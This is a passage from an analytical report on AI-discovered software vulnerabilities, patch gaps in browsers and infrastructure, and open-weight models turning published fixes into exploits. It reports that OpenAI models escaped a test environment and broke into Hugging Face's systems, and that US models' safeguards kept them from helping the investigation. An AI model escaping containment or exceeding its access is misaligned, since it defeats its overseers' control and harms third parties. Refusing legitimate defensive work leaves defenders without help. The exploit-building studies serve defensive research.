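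Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source projects did. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says repair was faster because these customers did not have to go through volunteers and a formal reporting process. Companies can also decide what counts as a vulnerability in their own code, so the two totals are not strictly comparable.

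### Why the May count was low

An early count was bound to show few fixes. People who find a flaw customarily keep it secret for 90 days while the maintainer repairs it. If the fix comes sooner, they wait about another 45 days so that users can install it. Some of the 1,596 reports were only days old on 22 May. A maintainer who received one on 20 May and fixed the flaw in July would have finished well within the 90 days, but the May count would not include that fix.

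Anthropic gave two more reasons. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for the fix and may miss it. Maintainers were also overloaded. Several said they had no spare capacity, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

In the same update, Anthropic wrote that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. The programme was still at an early stage, so this average could include only flaws that maintainers had fixed quickly. The average for all flaws, including those not yet patched, is probably a good deal longer.

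By November, the programme's newness explained much less. The 90 days for flaws reported by 22 May had run out by 20 August, eight days before the GLM-5.3 weights appeared. Even if all 629 fixes in the November count belonged to this first batch of 1,596 reports, 61 per cent of the batch would have had no known fix at least 164 days after being reported. Many of the fixes must belong to later reports, so the real share is higher. But Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the reports without outside review, and some proved to be duplicates or false alarms that never needed a fix.

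Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) acknowledges that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without public disclosure. Anthropic gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

The customary timetable for fixing a flaw barely fits in the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. If a maintainer uses the full 90 days and users then get 45 days to install the fix, the process takes 135 days. For it to end in time, Anthropic had to report the flaw within eight days of announcing Mythos Preview.

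From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to fix high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days to fix the rest, and will wait 30 days after a fix before it publishes full technical details. If the maintainer meets the deadline, a serious flaw would take at most 60 days from report to full publication, which is within even the short lag of 3 months. Anthropic's reason is that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to.

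A shorter deadline does not increase the time maintainers have to work on fixes, and a flaw that becomes public before it is fixed is more dangerous than one that stays secret. Anthropic plans to reduce maintainers' work by including a patch with its reports where possible. It will negotiate longer deadlines for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a technical specification.

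### Doubts about the figures

The security technologist Bruce Schneier criticized the May update in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He agreed that Anthropic was finding many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, but found it strange that almost none had a patch. He wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. He also said it was untrue that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do.

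The 90-day custom explains much of what puzzled Schneier in June, since publishing details of unfixed flaws would have helped attackers. His complaint about trust is stronger. Anthropic's ledger holds a hash of each finding, a short fingerprint computed from its details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against the hash to see whether Anthropic altered the finding. The hash cannot show before publication that the findings are serious. Epoch AI's review partly supports Schneier's comparison with other models on finding flaws, but contradicts it on exploiting them.

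In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the record a staggering failure, with 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. Anthropic reports 629 fixes, and Cornelißen traced the difference to how each number is counted. The 217 are ledger entries marked "fixed", whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of repair. Dividing by all 37,966 findings is also harsh, because most are unchecked candidates that no maintainer has seen. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article with an advertisement for its products.

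VulnCheck's figures on duplicates are more informative, with the ledger listing 2 in early September and more than 1,600 two months later. Some of this increase may reflect late bookkeeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches. But the increase is consistent with Anthropic's observation that other people are increasingly finding the same flaws, and some of those people may be attackers.

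Outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the candidate flaws they reviewed, but they had reviewed only 17 per cent of all the candidates. A flaw counts as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it.

Maintainers sometimes reject the flaws that AI reports or rate them as minor. In the spring, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five supposedly confirmed flaws from a Mythos scan, of which one was real and of low severity. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic that curl published, VulnCheck says the project rejected 19, confirmed 6 as low-severity and had yet to assess 9. Curl is a hard test, because security specialists had already checked it unusually thoroughly. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3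 per cent. The backlog is therefore less dangerous than its size suggests, but maintainers still have to sort through it to find the flaws that matter.

### After the weights came out

Little seemed to happen for more than a month after 28 August. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. He concluded that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more security incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk.

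Later in October, researchers and companies disclosed a rush of critical vulnerabilities, including PHP2Shell and several in GitLab, a platform that companies use to store and build software. People began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. He also mentions an increase in reported hacks and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though he warns that thefts are too common in cryptocurrency to be a good indicator.

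The October wave of disclosures does not by itself show that open-weight models caused harm. A disclosure is an announcement that a flaw exists, often with a fix, while exploitation means that an attacker has used the flaw. Disclosures should rise if defenders search harder, and the increase began long before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's count of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Each disclosure still creates some danger, because attackers can study it before users have installed the fix.

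The available figures on exploitation are low. VulnCheck counted 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic by 9 November and found evidence that attackers had used two of them. One was in Ghost, a publishing platform for websites, and let a stranger read anything in a site's database. Two is a minimum, because victims do not notice or report every attack. The count also covers only flaws that Anthropic found and reported, so it would exclude any flaw that a criminal discovered with GLM-5.3 and kept secret.

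There is no sign of GLM-5.3 in the incidents clearly linked to AI either. In the week it was announced, when its weights were still private, researchers at the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. A few weeks earlier, closed OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment during an evaluation and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on leading US models prevented them from helping.

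Z.ai presents its models as tools for defence, and its own ledger gives this some support. According to eWeek, the ledger listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects by mid-August, and Z.ai itself rated over 1,000 of them high or critical. The findings add to the same maintainers' workload.

On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his earlier view but was nervous about it. He now thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry handles software. He saw technology companies having to work much harder, but he did not see public infrastructure failing. He also gave more credit to AI safety writers who had predicted a period of instability rather than disaster.

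His claim about April is weaker than his description of September. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had had 143 days with Mythos Preview, so a quiet September cannot show what would have happened without that time. Supporters of Project Glasswing could say the preparation worked. The open-source figures offer limited support for this, since at least 86 per cent of the flaws confirmed by late August probably still had no fix. The partners' repairs to their own products may have mattered more, but nobody outside those companies can count them. Attackers may also have needed more than a month to put GLM-5.3 to use, or may have used it without anyone noticing. Investigators can link an attack to a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 only if the attacker leaves traces of the model behind.

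## Getting browser fixes to users before they are exploited

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on six versions of Firefox from September and October 2026, and the model broke into all six, guided by fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. This happened even though Firefox had almost every advantage a defender could want. Mozilla alone maintains the browser, which downloads its own updates. Mozilla also had early access to Mythos Preview, and it removed hundreds of old flaws months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out.

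### Mozilla's repairs

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. The number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases, about a third came from other models, and the rest came from older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input until it crashes.

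Mozilla's public advisories for Firefox 150 give a higher total, 316, because they group everything Mozilla's own staff found, by any method. Mozilla has since begun publishing a separate advisory for each bug. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) warns that counts of catalogued vulnerabilities are a poor measure of security, because companies don't have to list the flaws they find themselves.

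Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. Attackers may not have been able to use all 180, because Mozilla judges severity mainly by the kind of crash a bug causes and assumes the worst without trying to build an exploit. Some of the bugs were very old, including one that had been in the code for 20 years.

The work began before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Mozilla's recognition delay, r, was negative. In February, Anthropic sent Mozilla a first set of flaws, and Mozilla's engineers then built a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 searched the code file by file and tested the possible flaws it found. When Mythos Preview became available, the engineers only had to swap the model. More than 100 people contributed code, far more than most volunteer projects could call on.

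When Firefox 150 came out, Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is plausible for old flaws, which stay fixed once Mozilla removes them. But six months later there were still many flaws to fix. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, contained 167 security patches, according to *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026), though some of those flaws may have been in newer code.

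### How a fix reaches users

After a programmer at Mozilla or Google writes a browser fix and a colleague reviews it, the fix enters source code that anyone can read. At Mozilla, a change normally goes first into Nightly, an early test version, and then into Beta, where engineers look for new faults before the main release. Mozilla can also copy an important fix straight into an update for the current release, which it builds, tests and sends out in stages. Firefox downloads the update in the background, but the user stays unprotected until the browser restarts.

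The patch gap is the time between a security fix becoming visible and users having it installed. During that time, an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack people who still have the old version. Chrome's gap averaged 35 days until Google began updating the browser every two weeks in 2020, which cut the average to about 15, according to Google's *An update on Chrome security updates* (2023). These averages cover only the time until an update was released, so people who were slow to restart Chrome were exposed for longer.

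*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 19 days between a fix's publication and its release for a set of Firefox fixes from early 2026. Gaps like these were tolerable when building an exploit took a specialist several weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. In a 2020 study by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

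### Exploits within hours

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how much AI shortens that work. They gave Anthropic's models 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the programs in web pages, and turned off the models' safeguards. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the patched flaws and built exploits for 8 of them. Opus 4.8, the next best model, built two exploits. Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Mozilla had published the fix behind that first exploit 18 days before it released the Firefox version containing the fix.

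The models attacked the JavaScript engine in isolation from the rest of the browser. A real attacker would also have to get past Firefox's other protections, find victims and avoid detection.

The researchers repeated the test on 21 fixes to the core of Windows. Microsoft keeps the source code private, so the models had to compare the compiled programs before and after each update. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for about $2,000 each, and no other model built any. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. Ratings based on what human attackers can do may therefore no longer be a safe way to decide which updates can wait.

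Attackers can download GLM-5.3, which was not possible with Mythos Preview. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested what an unsophisticated attacker could do with GLM-5.3. Epoch AI gave the model each Firefox version, simple tools and only the information public on the day of release. It told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then left it to work alone.

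GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, each time producing a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. Such a page could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12. None of the companies hosting the model, including Z.ai, blocked the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

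Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, or about $17,000 for each of six versions. That total included preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment. A criminal group would also have to pay for preparation, though possibly less than Epoch, which was still working out how to run the test. After that, attacking each new version would cost the group about $1,000.

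To exploit the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 needed an undisclosed flaw as well as published fixes. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the model found this flaw independently in every attempt. The six successes therefore overstate what an attacker could do with published fixes alone. They also show that an open-weight model could find a serious flaw that Mozilla had missed after months of searching with stronger models. Epoch told Mozilla about the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159. Ament and colleagues expect later attacks to be harder as a result, but they have not established whether version 159 would withstand them.

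A similar effort against Chrome produced no comparable attack after about $100,000 of computing. Chrome was evidently harder for this model with these instructions, but the researchers did not take this as proof that Chrome is safer. They thought better instructions or a stronger model might succeed, and mentioned Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out the following week.

Mozilla also found indications that GLM-5.3 could exploit some of the flaws that Mozilla had fixed with help from stronger models, according to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on a post by Holley.

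### Why a longer lag does not close the patch gap

Suppose a fix has a patch gap of g days and an attacker needs e days to turn it into an exploit. The last users to update are exposed for

g − e

days, or not at all if e is larger than g. With a gap of 19 days and an attacker who needs 30, everyone has the fix in time. If the attacker needs only 2 days, the exposure lasts 17.

The open-weight lag, L, does not appear in this expression. A longer lag gives Mozilla more time to remove old flaws, and each flaw is harmless once users have installed the update. But once an open-weight model can build exploits, each newly published fix starts a new race that lasts hours or days, regardless of how long the lag was. A longer lag would help with that race only if Mozilla used the time to change how it delivers fixes.

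The timing of fixes therefore matters as well as their number. In April, few attackers had a model that could turn Mozilla's 423 fixes into exploits at low cost. By October, anyone with GLM-5.3 and some money could try. A large clean-up is safest if developers finish it and users restart their browsers while the strongest models are still closed. Google also did much of its clean-up in that period. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined.

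### Faster releases

Both companies have responded by releasing updates more often. Mozilla used to ship a major version every four weeks with one scheduled update in between. In *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, Meehan (2026) announced weekly updates and admitted that finished fixes had been waiting weeks to ship. In September Mozilla also halved the time between major versions to two weeks, a change it-daily had reported in advance in *Transition in September 2026*. Google updates Chrome weekly and is trying out two security releases a week.

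A finished fix has to wait for the next release. The waits below assume that fixes are finished at random times, that releases are evenly spaced, and that every finished fix goes into the next release.

| Time between releases | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 14 days | 28 days |
| Two weeks | 7 days | 14 days |
| One week | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| Half a week | 1.75 days | 3.5 days |

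Weekly releases remove most of the old delay, but the average wait is still longer than the 48 hours that GLM-5.3 was allowed. With two releases a week, the average wait falls to 42 hours, so fixes would arrive before some attacks but not the fastest, which took 12 hours. Testing adds to these waits, and according to Antipov, Firefox still needs several days of trials before a release.

Faster releases also don't protect users until they restart the browser. Google says that triage, repair, testing and release take one to two days, and that waiting for the user to restart can add significantly to the risk. Its engineers are working on "dynamic patching", which would replace parts of Chrome while it runs and make most full restarts unnecessary. On Macs, Chrome 150 already restarts itself when an update is waiting and no windows are open. These changes matter more as releases get faster, because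 waiting for a restart then makes up a larger share of the total delay.

Some protections can already reach users within hours. In October, less than three hours after receiving a report, Mozilla blocked a group of unsafe website certificates for all Firefox users with standard settings. Certificates are digital documents used to verify a site's identity. Mozilla only had to update a list that Firefox checks, without changing the browser's code, but few flaws can be fixed that way.

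### Keeping fixes private

Keeping a fix private within Mozilla until the update ships eliminates the part of the patch gap before release. Ament and colleagues recommend doing this wherever possible. Mozilla already hides some of the evidence by describing security fixes as ordinary improvements and keeping the bug reports closed until most users have updated. It has also resumed withholding regression tests until release. These tests check that a repaired bug has not returned, and they can show an attacker how to trigger it.

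Hiding only some of the information about a security fix offers limited protection against good models. GLM-5.3 identified the security fixes among ordinary changes without being told which they were. Xiao and colleagues removed the regression tests from the material they gave Mythos Preview, and it still built eight exploits from 18 fixes. To stop attackers from learning about flaws from the fixes, Mozilla would have to hide the changed code itself, which is awkward for a project that develops in public and relies on people trying out test versions.

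Full secrecy would also end on the day of release, because attackers can compare the new program with the old one, as Mythos Preview did with Windows, and attack anyone who has not yet updated. Ament and colleagues have not tested whether open-weight models can do this, but they expect the threat to grow. Private fixes would therefore help most when combined with quick restarts. A browser can offer both, but KIberblick reports that the researchers were especially worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

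### Making a single flaw insufficient

Another approach is to make each published fix less useful to an attacker. Firefox runs website code in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over that process usually still has to escape the sandbox to read the user's files, so an attack normally requires at least two flaws.

Mozilla plans to use this by publishing fixes to different layers of the browser at different times, so that an attacker could learn only one part of the necessary combination from recent changes. Antipov reports that Mozilla does not want the scheme to slow down repairs, and gives no starting date. Staggering the fixes would have made Epoch's attacks harder where GLM-5.3 could draw on several published fixes. It would have helped less with the latest versions, for which the model found the missing flaw by itself.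 The plan works only if such unpublished flaws are rare, so it depends on how thoroughly Mozilla has used the lag to remove old ones.

The evidence for stronger isolation is better. Researchers had found several ways out of Firefox's sandbox that relied on the same design weakness, and Mozilla changed the design instead of fixing each one separately. When Mozilla later had AI models attack the browser, they tried that route many times and failed, according to its logs. Such a change protects users against flaws that nobody has found yet, and once users have it, publishing it gives attackers no new opening.

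Xiao and colleagues and Google also favour rewriting important parts of software in languages such as Rust, which prevent many of the memory errors behind browser exploits. Rewriting takes much longer than patching. Most of Chrome's code is still in C++, which permits those errors, and Google describes the move to Rust as a long-term solution. It hopes AI will speed up projects that would once have taken years. Even so, a browser maker that began a rewrite when Mythos Preview appeared would have had only 143 days before GLM-5.3. That is enough time to replace some of the most error-prone parts, but very unlikely to be enough to rewrite the whole browser.

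## Installing updates in companies, hospitals and utilities

Browsers download their own updates, and people only have to restart them. In a company, hospital or utility, staff usually decide when to update a server, because a faulty update can halt a production line or close a ward. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully repair flaws that attackers were known to use, up from 32 days a year earlier.

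### From the supplier's update to a protected machine

Staff first need an inventory of every machine that runs the affected software. Office laptops are easy to list because they usually report to a central system. Forgotten servers are harder to find, and so is software that a supplier has built into another product.

Staff then test the update on a few machines to check that the programs that depend on it still work. After that they wait for a maintenance period, when they can take the system offline. If a hospital restarts its database server on one Sunday a month, a tested update waits about two weeks on average, and one that just misses a Sunday waits at least four. Installation may take only minutes, but large organisations often spread it over several days so that a fault does not hit every site at once. Some machines also need a visit from a technician.

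Finally, staff rescan the machines to confirm they run the new version. If attackers are already using the flaw, staff must also look for intruders, because an update does not remove someone who got in earlier. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is separate from the AI-testing centre CAISI, advises federal agencies to collect evidence from a machine's memory before they patch it. Switching the machine off would erase that evidence, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains.

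The time it takes to install an update varies greatly with the kind of machine. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), a report by the security company Qualys, covers 52 well-known flaws that attackers had used. The median repair time was consistently under 14 days on office computers and similar devices. It was 116 days for a flaw in Veeam's backup software, 125 for one in Oracle's WebLogic server software, and 232 for one in IOS XE, the software that runs Cisco's network equipment. Qualys blames the delays on limited maintenance periods, limits on downtime, and updates that staff must install by hand.

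### Equipment that takes longest

Before a hospital can safely install a Windows update on a scanner, the manufacturer has to confirm that the scanner still works correctly with the update and then release its own version of it. The hospital also has to find a time when no patient needs the scanner. The US Food and Drug Administration does not usually need to review a change made only for security, so most of the delay probably comes from the manufacturer's testing and the hospital's schedule.

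Industrial controllers run pumps, turbines and production lines for months without a break. Restarting one can stop the process it controls, so operators often save updates for a planned shutdown. A plant whose next shutdown is ten months away will miss a five-month window even if the update arrives on the first day.

Unsupported software may get no update. A post on jyn.dev, a programmer's blog, gives the example that a fix to Linux would not help a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. Microsoft ended regular support for that version in October 2023. An owner who cannot buy extended support has to replace the system.

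Slow patching matters more in some sectors than in others. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 38 per cent of the manufacturing breaches that Verizon examined and 20 per cent of the healthcare breaches, compared with 31 per cent overall. Healthcare organisations also lose a lot of data through staff mistakes, which updates don't prevent. These figures cover stolen or exposed data, so they are little help in judging attacks meant to stop a machine from working.

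### Log4j and other flaws that persist for years

Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to record events. In December 2021, the public learned of a flaw that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record specially written text, such as a false username. The developers released a fix almost at once and several corrections over the next few weeks.

Finding every copy of Log4j was the harder task. Suppliers had built it into thousands of products, sometimes inside another component, so many owners did not know they had it. Those who knew often had to wait for the supplier to issue a new version of the whole product. In July 2022, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

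Spring4Shell, a flaw in another building block of Java software, became public in March 2022. Qualys found that the median repair took 49 days, but the average was 266 because the slowest repairs took much longer than the rest.

The share of machines still vulnerable after a year depends partly on how they get the update. A year after the disclosure of a dangerous flaw in WinRAR, a program for compressing files, about 15 per cent of vulnerable machines still had it. For Follina, a flaw in a Windows support tool, the average organisation started with about 400 vulnerable machines and had 15 left after a year, or 4 per cent. Much of the difference is probably because Windows can install its own updates and WinRAR cannot.

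### How much is still exposed when the window closes

A simple model separates the machines that never get an update from those that get it slowly. Let f be the share that never gets it and t the time since the fix came out. Let H be the half-life, the time in which owners update half of the remaining machines that will ever get the fix. The share still exposed, U, is

U = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/H)

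If f is 10 per cent and the half-life H is 2 months, 55 per cent of machines are still exposed after two months and 26 per cent after five months.

Both figures can apply to the same 5-month window, because owners can't install a fix until the supplier has written it. If the fix arrives three months into the window, owners have two months left, and 55 per cent of machines are still exposed when the window closes. Delivering the fix two months sooner reduces that to 33 per cent, and so does halving H to one month. In this example, suppliers and owners can therefore reduce exposure equally.

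Qualys' records can replace the invented inputs. They cover flaws that attackers have already used, drawn from CISA's list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, and count each flaw on each machine as a separate case. The 2025 data contain 527 million cases.

| Time since CISA listed the flaw | Still open, 2022 | Still open, 2024 | Still open, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 61.5% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
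| 28 days | 44.6% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 days | 32.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 days | 25.8% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 days | 18.0% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The last three rows correspond to the short, middle and long lags of 3, 6 and 12 months. At the 2025 pace, about a fifth of cases would still be open after the short 3-month lag, even if owners could start on the first day. Interpolating between the rows gives roughly 27 per cent still open after two months and 16 per cent after five, much lower than the 55 and 26 per cent in the invented example.

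A reasonable measured value for f is 9 per cent, because the 2025 curve had almost stopped falling by the end of the year, dropping only 0.7 percentage points in the last 12 weeks. No single half-life fits the rest of the curve. With f at 9 per cent, the result at 7 days implies a half-life of 11 days, while the result at 182 days implies 42 days. Owners deal with the easy machines first, so early progress is a poor guide to later progress. A half-life chosen to match the result at 28 days predicts that 11 per cent of cases will still be open at 91 days, about half the share Qualys measured.

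The model works better when applied to one kind of machine at a time. Its H is the median repair time for machines that owners eventually update, so Qualys' medians can serve as half-lives. All the estimates below use 9 per cent for f, although the true share probably differs between products.

| Machines | Half-life | Exposed after 5 months | Exposed after 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office computers | 14 days | 9% | 13% |
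| Oracle WebLogic servers | 125 days | 48% | 74% |
| Cisco IOS XE equipment | 232 days | 67% | 85% |

An overall average therefore obscures the difference between office computers and infrastructure. Owners can update most office computers even if the fix comes late in the window, but about half or more of the infrastructure in the table stays exposed even if the fix comes on the first day.

The true figures are probably worse. Qualys counts from the day CISA lists a flaw, which may be well after the fix came out. Owners also have more reason to hurry with a listed flaw than with an unlisted one. The records cover only organisations that scan their machines with Qualys' products, so they leave out those that do not scan at all.

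Verizon's results look far worse than Qualys', although Qualys supplied data for Verizon's report. Verizon found that organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent, while Qualys counted 91 per cent of its cases as closed. This is probably because a single unpatched machine stops a repair from counting as full. If every machine had a 91 per cent chance of getting a fix, independently of the others, an organisation with 15 affected machines would fix all of them 24 per cent of the time, and an attacker may need only one unpatched machine. The 43-day median must also leave out most of the unfinished repairs, because a median over all the flaws could be calculated only if organisations had fixed at least half of them.

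### More fixes can mean slower repairs

Repair got worse in 2025 mainly because the number of cases grew by 78 per cent in a year. When owners did fix a flaw, the median time from detection to repair was 9 days, the same as in 2024. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes a possible "speed of light" for patching, a limit set by human review, maintenance periods and approvals. He concludes that gradually adding staff or tools cannot close the gap and that organisations need automated repair.

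Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells automated repair, and the company's own figures weaken the case for a fixed limit. Between 2022 and 2024 the number of cases more than quadrupled, but the share still open after four weeks fell from 45 to 27 per cent. Organisations can improve under a growing load, though they may be less able to absorb a sudden jump.

AI is likely to cause such a jump. In May 2026, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*). Project Glasswing adds to that wave. The Verizon and Qualys data all predate Mythos Preview, so repair in 2026 could be slower than the tables show. The half-life model leaves out this effect because it treats each fix as if owners had no others to install.

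### Attackers who start before the fix

The average time between a fix and the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual review by Google's security company Mandiant, estimates −7 days for 2025, which means that attackers were using these flaws an average of a week before a fix existed.

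This average includes only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few very early attacks can lower it a lot. Attackers exploited one Windows flaw 182 days before its disclosure. Of the 52 flaws that Qualys studied, attackers began exploiting half before disclosure and another three on the day of disclosure.

A late update is still worth installing, because the number of attackers usually grows. For about a month before the Follina vulnerability was disclosed, a few groups linked to China used it against selected targets. Russian military intelligence then used it against more than 500 Ukrainian targets, and ransomware gangs took it up later. Qualys measured exposure by multiplying the number of vulnerable machines by the days each stayed vulnerable, and found that 44 per cent of the average organisation's exposure came more than 23 days after disclosure. An owner who updated after three weeks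 was too late to stop the first attackers but could still keep out the ransomware gangs.

Extra time helps only if organisations use it to install updates. Attackers began exploiting the WebLogic flaw 71 days after its disclosure, but the average organisation took 242 days to fix it. Even if the attacks had started three months later, many organisations would still have been late.

None of this required a powerful open-weight model. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The open-weight lag gives defenders no extra time to fix flaws that attackers already know about. It delays only the additional attacks that a new model makes possible.

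### CISA's three-day deadline

On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws within three days; they previously had weeks. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that AI might further shorten the time between a fix and an attack.

The deadline depends on whether the machine is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether a successful attack gives full control. If all four are true, the agency has three days and must also check for intruders. Other combinations allow up to 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait until the next major upgrade.

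CISA expects agencies to make time for urgent repairs by postponing less important ones. At one large agency it studied, 1 per cent of flaws needed a repair within three days and 60 per cent could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the deadline "extremely aggressive" and notes that it assumes a fix or workaround already exists. In 2025, 68 per cent of cases were still open a week after listing, which supports these doubts, though many of those cases would not have fallen into the three-day group.

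Postponing fixes for minor flaws makes sense if agencies can tell which flaws attackers will use. By Qualys' count, only 357 of the 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025 could be exploited remotely, had working attack code and were in use by attackers. That share could grow if AI makes exploits easier to develop. Microsoft's ratings were already a poor guide to which Windows flaws Mythos Preview could trigger, and CISA adds a flaw to its list only after someone has exploited it.

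The new deadlines take effect too late to cover the period between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Agencies must follow them from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for the US government. That is 244 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 101 days after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. FedRAMP brought its own rules for cloud companies forward from June 2027 to the same date, but gives companies that are not ready until 7 March 2027. Private hospitals and utilities are not required to meet the deadlines, although CISA encourages them to follow the same approach.

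### Clinton's 18 hard months

Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, forecast in June 2026 that open-weight models would catch up in 7 to 10 months and that about 18 hard months would follow. They caught up sooner, at least for building exploits. GLM-5.3's weights were out in August, while seven months would have ended in November even if counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. If the hard period began in August, 18 months would last until the end of February 2028.

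Judging by the repair data, 18 months is plausibly enough for most machines but too short for the slowest. If the 2025 curve kept falling at the rate of its last 12 weeks, between 7 and 8 per cent of cases would still be open after 18 months. That estimate is for a fix released at the start of the period. Each later fix also takes a long time to install everywhere, so the hard period can end on time only if fewer serious new flaws appear as well.

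The September post on jyn.dev argues that deploying fixes is now the hard part. It responds to GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 that runs on hardware costing about $5,000 to $15,000. The post says the best models can help find and fix flaws faster than people can, but cannot visit a substation or shorten a carefully staged rollout. It cautions that warnings may pile up with nobody acting on them, and calls for governments to set deadlines based on risk and pay for the repairs, especially in hospitals and local government.

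The infrastructure figures support this argument, but it does not yet hold for open-source software. Most of the flaws confirmed through Glasswing probably still had no fix when the GLM-5.3 weights came out, so owners had nothing to install. As maintainers release fixes, the delay will shift to owners installing them.

The post recommends that critical systems accept updates only from someone who is physically present. This would stop an attacker from sending a false update over the network, but it would also slow deployment, because every genuine update would need a visit. For a utility with hundreds of remote sites, that could add weeks to H.

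### Isolating or retiring what owners cannot patch

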